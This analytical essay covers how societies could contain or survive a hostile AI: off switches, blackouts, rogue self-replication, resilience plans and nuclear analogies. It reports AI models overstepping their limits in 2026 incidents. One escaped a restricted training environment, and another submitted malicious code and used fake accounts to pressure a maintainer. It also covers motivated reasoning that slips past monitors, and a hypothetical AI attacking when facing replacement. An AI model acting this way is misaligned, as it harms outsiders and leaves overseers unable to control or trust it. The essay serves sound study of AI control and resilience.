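People are at a disadvantage here because they need food and clean water all the time, while a copy of an AI on a disk needs nothing until someone or something switches it on. The simplified formula for economic recovery shows how quickly the stocks people need grow as production falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a damaged society produces 70% of what it needs and raises that share by 5 percentage points a month. It can get by with stocks worth 0.9 months of consumption. If it blacks out its own grid and production falls to 30%, it needs 4.9 months of stocks, more than five times as much.

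How well a pulse would work depends on how much the AI still needs people. If it has shielded robots that can repair power stations, it may recover sooner than its opponents. If it relies on millions of human workers, a blackout could stop it for as long as people refused to reconnect its data centres. But repair crews and power companies might be able to stop an AI that dependent without a pulse, by cutting off its data centres one by one instead of blacking out a continent.

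An AI might have reason to fight from such a weak position. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical AI that escapes because it considers designing its own successor too risky, and ends up in what some commentators call a war with humans. This AI would be a much weaker opponent than the one Vermeer assumed.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would be constrained by computation, information theory and physics. This is a fair answer to stories in which AI can do anything, but defenders benefit from these limits only if they can exploit them in time.

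The options can also interfere with each other. Vermeer suggests using specialised AI first, then an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and a pulse only if everything else has failed. The order matters because a hunter/killer AI must travel over the same networks as its target. If the government shut down the internet first, the hunter could not reach most of the machines it was meant to clean, and a pulse might destroy the data centres it ran on.

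Vermeer concluded that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that prevention is therefore essential. His findings apply most strongly to a country acting alone, in a hurry and without a plan, because he chose the options with that case in mind. He thought governments and companies that had planned together beforehand might manage many local, regional and national responses, with less harm to the public.

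Some work on narrower off switches has begun. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm about an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is far quicker than a week of argument over who is to blame, but somebody or something has to notice the agent first. When Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, half escaped detection in all ten trials.

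The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid licence. Authorities could then stop an AI's computers by withholding the licence, without cutting off the electricity supply. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to strengthen them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and countries with access to advanced AI chips would have to ensure that every one had the mechanism.

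## Real AI incidents in 2026 and how they were contained

In 2026, AI models from several companies targeted real computers during training and safety tests, giving off switches their first serious trials. Two of these incidents, at OpenAI and at a British government institute, show how people noticed the misbehaviour and stopped it.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had already disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI also held back a new model,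 GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The containment did not go smoothly. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, OpenAI's kill switch failed. The company has since made several changes:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access, and monitoring stops a job automatically if a model reaches the network anyway.
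- A central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses.
- Staff must review a model before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before its release.
- OpenAI has begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration.

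Models can look for gaps in containment much faster than staff can, but the testing helps only if the models report what they find. Demski's worry about letting a misaligned AI design the defences applies here too.

The pause is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that disasters do not change what people do. A fairly small incident made a leading company stop its most important work for eleven days. The company then went back to training stronger models, so the evidence is limited.

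### An attack on a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. In July 2026 it was running a hacking exercise in which models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To test the models' full abilities, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and acted this way in nine of them.

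In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the task by permitted means and treated an unrelated open-source project as part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project, then created fake accounts and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

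The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI has found no resulting harm in the outside world, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

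An hour is quick, but the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, up to three days before anyone noticed. The technology site XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that the worst run ended when the model reached its limit on how much text it could process. If so, that attack ended because of a routine limit rather than a decision to stop it.

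Stopping a run also did not undo everything it had started. One agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts.

The misconduct was partly due to flaws in the exercise. In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited using the network that the intended solution required, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. But AISI also saw misconduct in runs with adequate instructions.

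### What happened when AISI replayed the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They wanted to find out whether the model attacked because it believed its victim was fictional, which might excuse the attack.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described people as simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue. They counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

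Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs that contained the full set of 16 additions. Yet when the researchers asked it directly after only about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. It pointed to a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited dates in 2026 as a sign that its environment was artificial, when the year really was 2026. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, though they had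 no detailed information about it.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how widespread the behaviour was.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

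Some of the low figures are less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did not attack, their reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might attack more often. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its reasoning in 89% of runs included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently in a setting it took to be real.

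The later Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the test.

### The incidents that nobody would record

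All this gives some support to people who doubt the sudden-takeover scenario. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger in public, with poor odds of success, and left a trail investigators could follow. If misaligned systems usually behave like that, people will see many failed attacks by weak systems before they face a strong one.

However, Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise. Nothing in AISI's investigation suggests that it wanted power, so it had little reason to wait for a better moment. The argument for sudden takeover concerns a system that conceals its aims until it is likely to win. A system that does this well does not appear in incident reports, and if one had already taken over, nobody would be able to publish a report. Incident reports therefore overrepresent careless systems.

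A clean record is stronger evidence that no deployed system is secretly hostile when investigators are more likely to catch one that is. In an example with invented numbers, someone thinks it equally likely that no deployed systems are secretly hostile or that ten are. If investigators have a 5% chance of catching each hostile system, they would miss all ten about 60% of the time, so finding none should lower the estimated probability that the hostile systems exist from 50% to about 37%. If investigators have a 50% chance of catching each one, finding none should lower it to about 0.1%.

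The true detection rate is unknown, but investigators have missed activity that the models were not trying to hide. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 records of past runs. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January 2026, until August, when staff collecting records for METR noticed that the scan had left some of them out.

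Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that there were few other unconcealed intrusions of this kind. It is weaker evidence against hidden ones, partly because the reviewer belonged to the same family of models as those under investigation.

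Motivated reasoning also makes monitoring harder. Many monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. A model can escape notice this way without meaning to deceive its monitor.

According to Redwood Research, Anthropic argued in April 2026 that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in its model Mythos Preview. If that is right, a clean result is strong evidence against such misalignment. But the summer's incidents made Anthropic less confident about alignment in general. It cited this uncertainty when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low".

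Planted attacks give a more direct estimate of how often monitoring misses an attack, because the testers know how many there are to find. Anthropic's exercise with 40 simulated attacks, half of which escaped detection every time, is therefore more informative than any number of detected real incidents. But it measures only how well monitoring catches attacks the testers thought of, and a system more capable than the testers might choose others.

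### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

OpenAI and AISI could end these incidents because the models ran on computers that they or their partners controlled. Users of a hosted model send requests over a network to the developer's machines, which run the model. The developer can stop the output, close an account or replace the model for everyone at once.

Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on a suitable computer, alter it and pass it on. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it can remove the file from its site and publish a safer version, but it cannot change or delete the copies other people have, as officials found in the European table-top exercises.

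Governments could still order cloud companies not to run the model, and could seize machines that did. The largest open models need expensive specialised chips, which limits the number of places to look. But this would take days or months rather than 35 seconds, and would require other countries to cooperate.

Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders first face a new ability in models they can switch off, and months later in models they can't. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo,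 was about six months behind. The estimates may differ because Raschka used scores on general benchmarks.

Anthropic first deployed Mythos 5 in June 2026. If open models trail it by the gap Epoch AI reports, they would match its hacking ability around the start of 2027. They might not attack strangers as readily as Mythos 5, but their developers could not stop them if they did.

### Could copies survive a hunt by the authorities?

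An AI that ran copies of itself on scattered computers would pose the same problem even if no one had published its weights. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes AI agents that obtain their own weights, earn money, pay for computers and run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. Fraud could bring in enough money, and the authorities would struggle to find copies spread over many small, hidden sites.

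AISI followed in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of tests for the separate skills involved. The best models of the time could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Those results are now old, and the fake accounts that Mythos 5 created suggest that identity checks have become less of an obstacle, although code-sharing sites require less proof of identity than banks do.

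Whether the copies would persist depends on a race between growth and closure. Suppose they earn enough to increase their number by a fraction g each month, and the authorities then shut down a fraction d. The population keeps growing if

(1 + g) × (1 − d) > 1.

If there were 1,000 copies at the start and their number grew by 20% a month (both figures are invented), the authorities would have to shut down more than a sixth of the copies every month to reduce the total.

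| Share of copies closed each month | Monthly change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% growth | About 6,300 copies after two years |
| 25% | 10% decline | One copy left after about five and a half years |
| 50% | 40% decline | One copy left after a little over a year |

Nobody would know these rates at the start, so the second case would feel like a long struggle for years, even though the authorities were winning throughout. An emergency shutdown of the internet might at best slow the growth.

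The calculation assumes that all copies are equally easy to find, which favours the authorities. In practice, they would shut down the careless copies first, and the survivors would be harder to catch. The same selection effect shapes the incident record, but here it would make the remaining opponents more dangerous over time.

Copies that survived in hiding would still be far from taking over. If their weights stayed fixed, they would not become more capable while the defenders' systems improved, so a population that was threatening in its first month might be little more than a criminal nuisance two years later. To keep up, the copies would have to retrain themselves or switch to a newer model. Open models are only months behind the best, so the copies could download one, but it might not share their aims.

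## Plans to make society able to withstand loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes responses to several emergencies, including one in which hidden copies of an AI must be shut down. Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, published the framework in May 2026. He thinks work on AI safety has focused almost entirely on prevention, partly because people assumed that nobody could manage a real loss of control. Others have since proposed broader plans for living with AI failures, from keeping manual controls in power stations to storing food at home.

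### Matching the response to the incident

A response plan is no use if regaining control is impossible, so Gruetzemacher would do all the work on such cases before control is lost. If regaining control is possible but would require extreme sacrifices, people need a plan to stop the AI, remove the threat and recover.

He divides the costly cases into adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which no AI does so deliberately. In an accidental incident, for example, many AI agents might react to one another faster than people can follow, or compete for electricity until they exhaust the supply.

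Accidents of this kind stop when something breaks the connection between the systems. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safe limits. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

A hostile AI would adapt to the response and could exploit a quick reset, so officials facing one should escalate in deliberate steps and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher borrows the idea of an escalation ladder from Kahn and another nuclear strategist, Thomas Schelling. Their ladders were meant to signal resolve to an enemy, while his is mainly meant to keep the response proportionate and ensure that senior enough people approve each step.

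| Severity | Steps against a hostile AI | Circuit-breakers for an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: disrupts one data centre at most | Watch it more closely, isolate particular systems, use other AI against it | Kill switches, isolated test environments, compulsory human approval |
| Class 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Divide or shut down networks, deny it computers, coordinate with other countries | Emergency shutdown orders across industries, division of national networks |
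| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cut off power and production, accepting catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting the links between them |

Staff at OpenAI and AISI used Class 0 measures in 2026, although neither incident was costly enough to meet Gruetzemacher's definition of loss of control. He expects a big jump from Class 0 to Class 1, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond two or three. As a rule, a response should do less harm than the incident itself.

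The right response to a hostile AI also depends on how capable it is and how deeply it has embedded itself. A capable AI that has just escaped may still rely on a few computers that people can identify. During this short period, a small response could work, but only if officials act before they know much about the AI.

The scheme fits sudden accidents better than slow ones. Gruetzemacher counts gradual disempowerment as an accidental loss of control, but a circuit-breaker trips only at a set threshold. A society that hands over a few more decisions to AI each year might never reach one.

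### Stopping an AI and then finding it

The first stage is containment, which requires stopping the AI from acting freely but not destroying it. An AI operating worldwide needs data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity, which Gruetzemacher lists roughly in order of how much shutting them down would harm people.

The next stage, threat neutralisation, means making sure that the AI cannot return. If officials restore power and networks too early, they will have to start over. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on household devices, with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the restrictions are ending, the program reassembles the AI, which now has information about why its first attempt failed.

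To prevent this, data centres could restart in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers examine them. A government could also replace the network and computing equipment, or leave the networks off indefinitely. Gruetzemacher would use a hunter/killer AI at this stage, because such an AI can't cut off a rogue system's resources quickly enough to contain it. Vermeer wanted to release the hunter/killer AI earlier, before an internet shutdown could cut it off from its targets.

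Recovery then has to repair damage from both the AI and the response to it. Gruetzemacher would judge it partly by whether people can still change course afterwards. He would consider a recovery inadequate if electricity is restored but a few officials or companies keep their emergency powers.

The framework does not cover detection and verification, which are how officials would learn whether an AI was out of control and whether the cause was an attack or an accident. They need to know both before they can choose a column in the table. RAND's players spent much of their first meeting arguing about similar questions.

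### Two kinds of resilience

Gruetzemacher uses "resilience" for two rather different things. One is hardening, which aims to turn impossible recoveries into costly ones by closing off the easiest routes to a decisive strategic advantage. He gives two examples:

- Robots would stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. The check would be built into the hardware, so that software could not override it.
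- Every large power station and grid would keep a physical off switch that nobody could disable over a network. Restarting would require two people to prove their identity in person.

Monitoring the equipment used to engineer organisms would also remove a weapon that appears in many takeover stories, including *AI 2027*.

The other kind is preparation for the shutdown itself, for which Gruetzemacher prioritizes food, medicines and power. He argues that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. This matters most against a hostile AI, because a circuit-breaker works without anyone's permission.

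A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a shutdown would certainly stop the AI. Let p be the probability that the AI would otherwise cause a disaster, L the number of people who would die in that disaster, and C the number who would die in the shutdown. Ordering the shutdown saves lives on average if

p × L > C.

Suppose the disaster would kill 200,000 people and a shutdown of an unprepared region would kill 20,000 (invented figures). Officials would need to be more than 10% sure of the threat before they could expect a shutdown to save lives. If preparation cut deaths from the shutdown to 2,000, that threshold would fall to 1%. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown but doubts that officials could get it quickly, so preparation that lowers the confidence they need is valuable.

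The drawback is more false alarms. If officials acted whenever the probability was just over 1%, about 99 in 100 shutdowns would be unnecessary, and each would still kill 2,000 people.

### A ten-day shutdown

Gruetzemacher gives no figures for how long a region could manage, so the numbers in this example are also invented. Suppose a hostile AI has spread through the data centres and office networks of a region with five million people. The government cuts off electricity and data links, and engineers with portable generators need ten days to check the machines.

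| | Lasts without preparation | Lasts with preparation | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water | 4 days | 14 days | Supplies at home, local depots, hand-operated or generator-driven pumps |
| Hospitals and medicines | 3 days | 12 days | Fuel for generators, paper records, reserves of essential drugs |
| Government | 2 days | 20 days | Radios, printed plans, officials with clear authority to act |

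Food runs short even if the warehouses are full, because shops cannot take card payments or place orders, and filling stations cannot pump diesel into the lorries. A depot within walking distance avoids most of these problems if somebody has decided how to share out the food.

Hospitals have generators, but people who depend on medical equipment at home may not. Pharmacists need to know who takes which drugs, and insulin has to stay cool. A shutdown in midwinter would be worse, because many homes would lose their heating.

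Local government fails first in this example, when the batteries in its communications equipment run out. By the third day, officials cannot find out which hospital needs fuel or tell people where to collect water. They may have to restore power while about four-fifths of the machines are still unchecked, which could let the AI return.

Better supplies of food and fuel alone would not help, because the region would still lose its government after two days. With all three preparations, it could last twelve days, long enough for the engineers to finish their checks. But if the checks took two weeks, the hospitals would run out of fuel first.

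In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), George Franco, a retired US Army Special Forces officer, calls for civil defence against AI-enabled attacks and argues that neighbouring regions might not be able to help. After a storm, the United States sends crews and supplies from places the storm missed. An AI attack could hit many places at once, so each community would have to rely more on itself.

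### Four other plans

Franco wants governments to train volunteers in first aid and rescue, set up local stockpiles, and encourage people to buy generators, solar panels and batteries. He points to Sweden and Taiwan, which both have comprehensive civil defence programmes. He recommends that industry adopt the American military's practice of having three backups for every essential system. He notes that when hackers attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, one of its failings may have been poor planning for manual shutdown and restart.

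*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses on an earlier stage, before an AI has the access it needs to do great harm. It recommends limiting where people use an AI, what the AI can affect and what it has permission to do. For example, a system that schedules grid repairs may not need the ability to switch off a substation.

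However, Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to erode these limits. Society would then enter a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI had enough access to cause a disaster if it turned out to be misaligned or malfunctioned. They think a disaster would then very likely happen eventually, and that "every deployment is a roll of the dice". People could at best keep postponing it through testing, monitoring and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

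That conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster within a century would be about 63%. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total chance would stay below 2% over any length of time. Stix and colleagues give good reasons for doubting that the risk will reach zero, but it could still fall quickly enough to give society a good chance of avoiding disaster altogether.

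They also surveyed how other writers imagine loss of control. They found 40 scenarios in 130 works, and 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in extinction, and the other eight were terrible but possible to contain. This is some evidence against the charge that threat modelers dwell on total defeat, but the sample is small, and the team excluded disempowerment as too uncertain.

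*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes partial loss of control as normal. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. People can lose that ability at one level and keep it at another. The *Titanic*, for example, could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, most passengers would probably have reached New York if there had been enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation. Chin and colleagues want to build societies in which failures die down, as this one could have, instead of spreading.

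They also warn that trying to regain full control can do more damage than the original failure. In their example, an AI system that watches a border becomes unreliable, so the government sends troops to replace it. The neighbouring country takes this for aggression, and a technical fault leads to a war. Officials considering an emergency shutdown face a similar danger.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of RAND sets aside the most extreme scenarios and applies an idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected. Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to become a regular part of using AI, and he recommends ways for everyone from individuals to national governments to address them.

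| Plan | What governments should do |
|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Identify high-stakes uses of AI, restrict access and permissions, and prepare emergency responses |
| Chin and colleagues | Place heavier duties on AI companies as society comes to depend on them, encourage competitors, and teach people to use AI safely |
| Jackson | Keep essential services able to run without AI, check who may legally cut off a data centre's power, and practise for AI accidents |
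| Small Wars Journal | Train volunteers, stock local depots, harden infrastructure, and screen people who use the most dangerous models |

The plans are largely compatible. The restrictions that Stix and colleagues recommend make an incident less likely, while Jackson and Franco try to limit the harm when one happens. Jackson's question about legal authority is among the easiest to settle. Firefighters clearly have the authority to cut power to a burning building, but it is much less clear who could cut power to a data centre that looks normal and serves hundreds of other customers. Jackson also wants data centres to develop ways to stop one customer's AI without switching off everyone else's.

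### Is resilience politically easy?

Gruetzemacher calls resilience "politically tractable and immediately actionable", unlike a pause in AI development, which is contentious, or alignment, which may prove too hard. This claim has some support. President Trump feared that too much regulation would slow American AI, but in June 2026 he signed an order that put the Treasury in charge of coordinating the search for software flaws. Small Wars Journal reports that the same order made government review of new models voluntary.

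But several parts of Gruetzemacher's plan look hard to carry out. He says that preparing to escalate against a hostile AI would be politically difficult, and that rules on dangerous biotechnology would be harder to pass than security improvements. He knows of no state that has acted on the years of research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. He is also unsure which organisation could manage the hardening programme, and much of it might achieve little unless most countries took part.

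Another obstacle Jackson identifies is that a company can protect itself and still suffer when a less careful supplier fails, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. Manual backups also cost money every year, even when nobody uses them.

To overcome this reluctance, Jackson appeals to self-interest. He argues that a country that limits the damage from AI accidents could overtake the country that developed advanced AI first. In his illustration, the second country starts later but has 5% lower costs. As an example with invented figures, suppose AI brings the leader benefits of 100 a year and accidents cost it 95, leaving a gain of 5. The second country starts five years later with the same benefits but costs of 90.25, so it gains 9.75 a year. Its total gain matches the leader's a little over ten years after the leader began.

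But if the leader loses only 20 a year to accidents, the same 5% saving would take 405 years to close the gap. So self-interest is a strong argument for resilience only if AI accidents consume a large share of the benefits, and a government that expects few accidents has little reason to accept that argument. Software repairs and clearer legal powers are probably politically easy, but it is much harder to win support for the stocks and backup systems that would get a region through ten days without power.

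### Would resilience deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher also argues that an AI would be less likely to attempt a takeover if it expected humans to shut down its infrastructure and survive. This only works if the threat is credible, and an AI might not believe that a government would black out a country that could not feed itself without electricity. Preparing the country to survive a blackout would make the threat more believable.

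The argument is reasonable for an AI that has something to lose. Suppose it has a 5% chance of winning if it attacks now and a 30% chance of eventually getting what it wants if it behaves. It has no reason to attack, and would have even less if hardening society cut its chance of winning to 2.5%. But if its developers were about to replace it, its chance of getting what it wants by behaving might fall to 1%. Then it would attack even with a 2.5% chance of winning. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems expecting replacement may take large risks.

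Deterrence could also change an AI's method but not its aim. Gruetzemacher wants hardening to force an AI away from reliable technical attacks and towards riskier ones, such as persuading people. Persuasion gives people more chances to notice the attempt, but it is also how Agent-5 won control in *AI 2027*. An AI deterred from a sudden takeover might wait, or try to gain influence gradually.

In AISI's hacking exercises, practical obstacles seemed to discourage some models from attacking outsiders, so hardening could prevent some attacks. But accidents cannot be deterred, and the threat of a blackout would probably not have deterred Mythos 5 either, because it was only trying to finish its task.

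Preparations might provoke an attack, much as critics feared that Cold War shelters would. An AI that saw the robot controls and power switches being installed might act before they were finished. This is mainly a reason to install the most important controls early, while AI systems are too weak to take advantage of the time installation takes.

### Stronger systems, weaker skills and reckless developers

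A much more capable AI might find a gap that no human designer had noticed. Gruetzemacher replies that people do not have to outsmart it if their defences rest on mathematics and physics. Software cannot close a switch that has no connection to a computer, however intelligent the software is. But people have to design, install and operate the switch correctly, and an AI could persuade one of them to close it. Gruetzemacher also assumes that systems considered secure today would withstand a superintelligence, and he says experts would need to compile an exhaustive list of the conditions for keeping control possible. Missing one condition could let the AI get past the defences. Hardening is therefore more convincing as a way to delay an AI and make its plans less certain than as a guarantee.

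Manual backups are useless if nobody can operate them, so dependence on AI weakens this kind of resilience. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On fractions, they solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. They also gave up more often. These were short exercises, so they show how quickly reliance can affect performance but not whether an experienced grid engineer would forget how to restart a power station.

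The payments company Klarna said its AI system did the work of 700 customer service agents, and it sharply slowed hiring. Service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company went back to recruiting people. It could do so because people with the right skills were still available. A country that had run its railways with AI for 20 years might not find enough signallers to switch back.

Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations introduce AI in small, reversible steps and keep a fallback for each. They also cite research which found that management consultants who used AI selectively improved their own skills, while those who delegated both the analysis and the judgement learned nothing new. Skills can therefore survive if people keep using them, but that means doing some work by hand that a machine could do more cheaply. The commercial pressure that Stix and colleagues expect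 to erode limits on AI would also discourage this.

Market concentration makes the problem worse. Three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market for business access to language models in late 2025, so an emergency that forced one of them to switch off its models could halt services at thousands of firms. Chin and colleagues propose stricter duties for the largest suppliers, like those for banks whose failure could bring down other banks. More competition would also help, although it would give governments more developers to watch.

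Finally, preparation could encourage developers to take more risks because society seemed able to cope. If stockpiles halved the harm from each recoverable disaster but the extra risk-taking doubled the number of these disasters, people would be no safer. They would be worse off if it also made an unrecoverable disaster more likely, since stockpiles would not reduce that risk.

Jackson argues for resilience in addition to prevention, which he considers necessary but insufficient. But he recommends resilience measures partly because they "support national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability". A government that accepted this reasoning might develop AI faster and lose the safety it had gained. Tying preparation to limits on development would reduce this danger, but it would also bring back the political fight that Gruetzemacher hoped to avoid.

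The strongest reply is that much of the preparation would be worthwhile even without an AI disaster. Local food stores and hospital fuel help after storms and ordinary power cuts, and better disease surveillance helps against natural epidemics. Jackson adds that most of these measures work before anyone knows who or what caused the emergency. But governments would have to justify coded authorisations for robots and safe modes for data centres mainly by the risk from AI.

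## Where the nuclear arguments apply to AI and where they fail

The plans for surviving a hostile AI borrow openly from nuclear strategy, including Gruetzemacher's escalation ladder and the hope that endurance will deter an attack. Borrowing these ideas makes sense only where an AI attack would resemble a nuclear one. The table compares the two kinds of attack on five points that mattered in the nuclear cases.

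| | Nuclear attack by a state | Attack by a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the first blow relative to the target | From damaged industry to a paralysed country, depending on the bombs | From one data centre to almost everyone alive, depending on what the AI can reach |
| Further attacks | Need surviving weapons and someone to give orders | Need working computers, and sometimes laboratories or robots |
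| Speed of recovery | Both sides lose people, factories and transport | A stored copy can restart in minutes, but power stations and chip factories take far longer |
| Command and organisation | A few dozen weapons could cut leaders off from their forces | Leaders may survive but be unable to trust their networks |
| Effect of preparation on the attacker | A state may hold back to save its cities | An AI may have nothing comparable to lose |

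The nuclear arguments carry over best on organisation and worst on deterrence.

### The first blow and the ones after it

Nuclear planners changed their minds about a long war when the expected first blow grew larger. The Harmon committee expected the Soviet Union to fight on after losing 30 to 40% of its industrial capacity, but the hydrogen bomb soon made fighting on after such a blow look hopeless for Britain. In both cases, planners could at least start from a number of bombs. AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Any estimate of what a hostile AI could destroy on its first day is therefore less reliable than Harmon's and will probably go out of date sooner.

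An AI attacker may also depend on its target for electricity and other things it needs to operate, whereas no nuclear power depended on its enemy in this way. Until an AI can keep itself running, that dependence makes a contest more likely than the nuclear cases suggest.

The comparison is less encouraging for repeated attacks, because the nuclear recovery estimates assume that the attacks stop. A hostile AI with access to networks could keep attacking with little effort, though engineers would close some routes as they repaired flaws. An opponent that undid half of each month's repairs would double the stocks a damaged society needs, according to the formula for those stocks. The economists' estimates therefore apply to AI only once people have contained it.

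### Recovering while the enemy improves

A nuclear arsenal does not improve during a war that lasts a few weeks, but an AI might if it controls enough computers to train its successor. A longer war would then be more dangerous for the survivors, even if their repairs were going well, because the next attack may come from a stronger system. Hidden copies of the AI without enough computers for training would fall behind instead.

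Whether a long struggle favours people depends largely on who controls the big data centres. This complicates the case for a general blackout, which stops the defenders' AI as well as the attacker's. A blackout makes sense if the hostile system is improving faster than the defenders' AI, but not if that system is already cut off from large-scale computing power.

AI may also run the systems that people need for recovery. A railway might lack managers after a nuclear attack because they were dead, whereas after an AI attack they could be alive and at work but afraid to use their timetables, stock records and signalling software. They would have to either run a few trains by hand or trust a system that the hostile AI might control.

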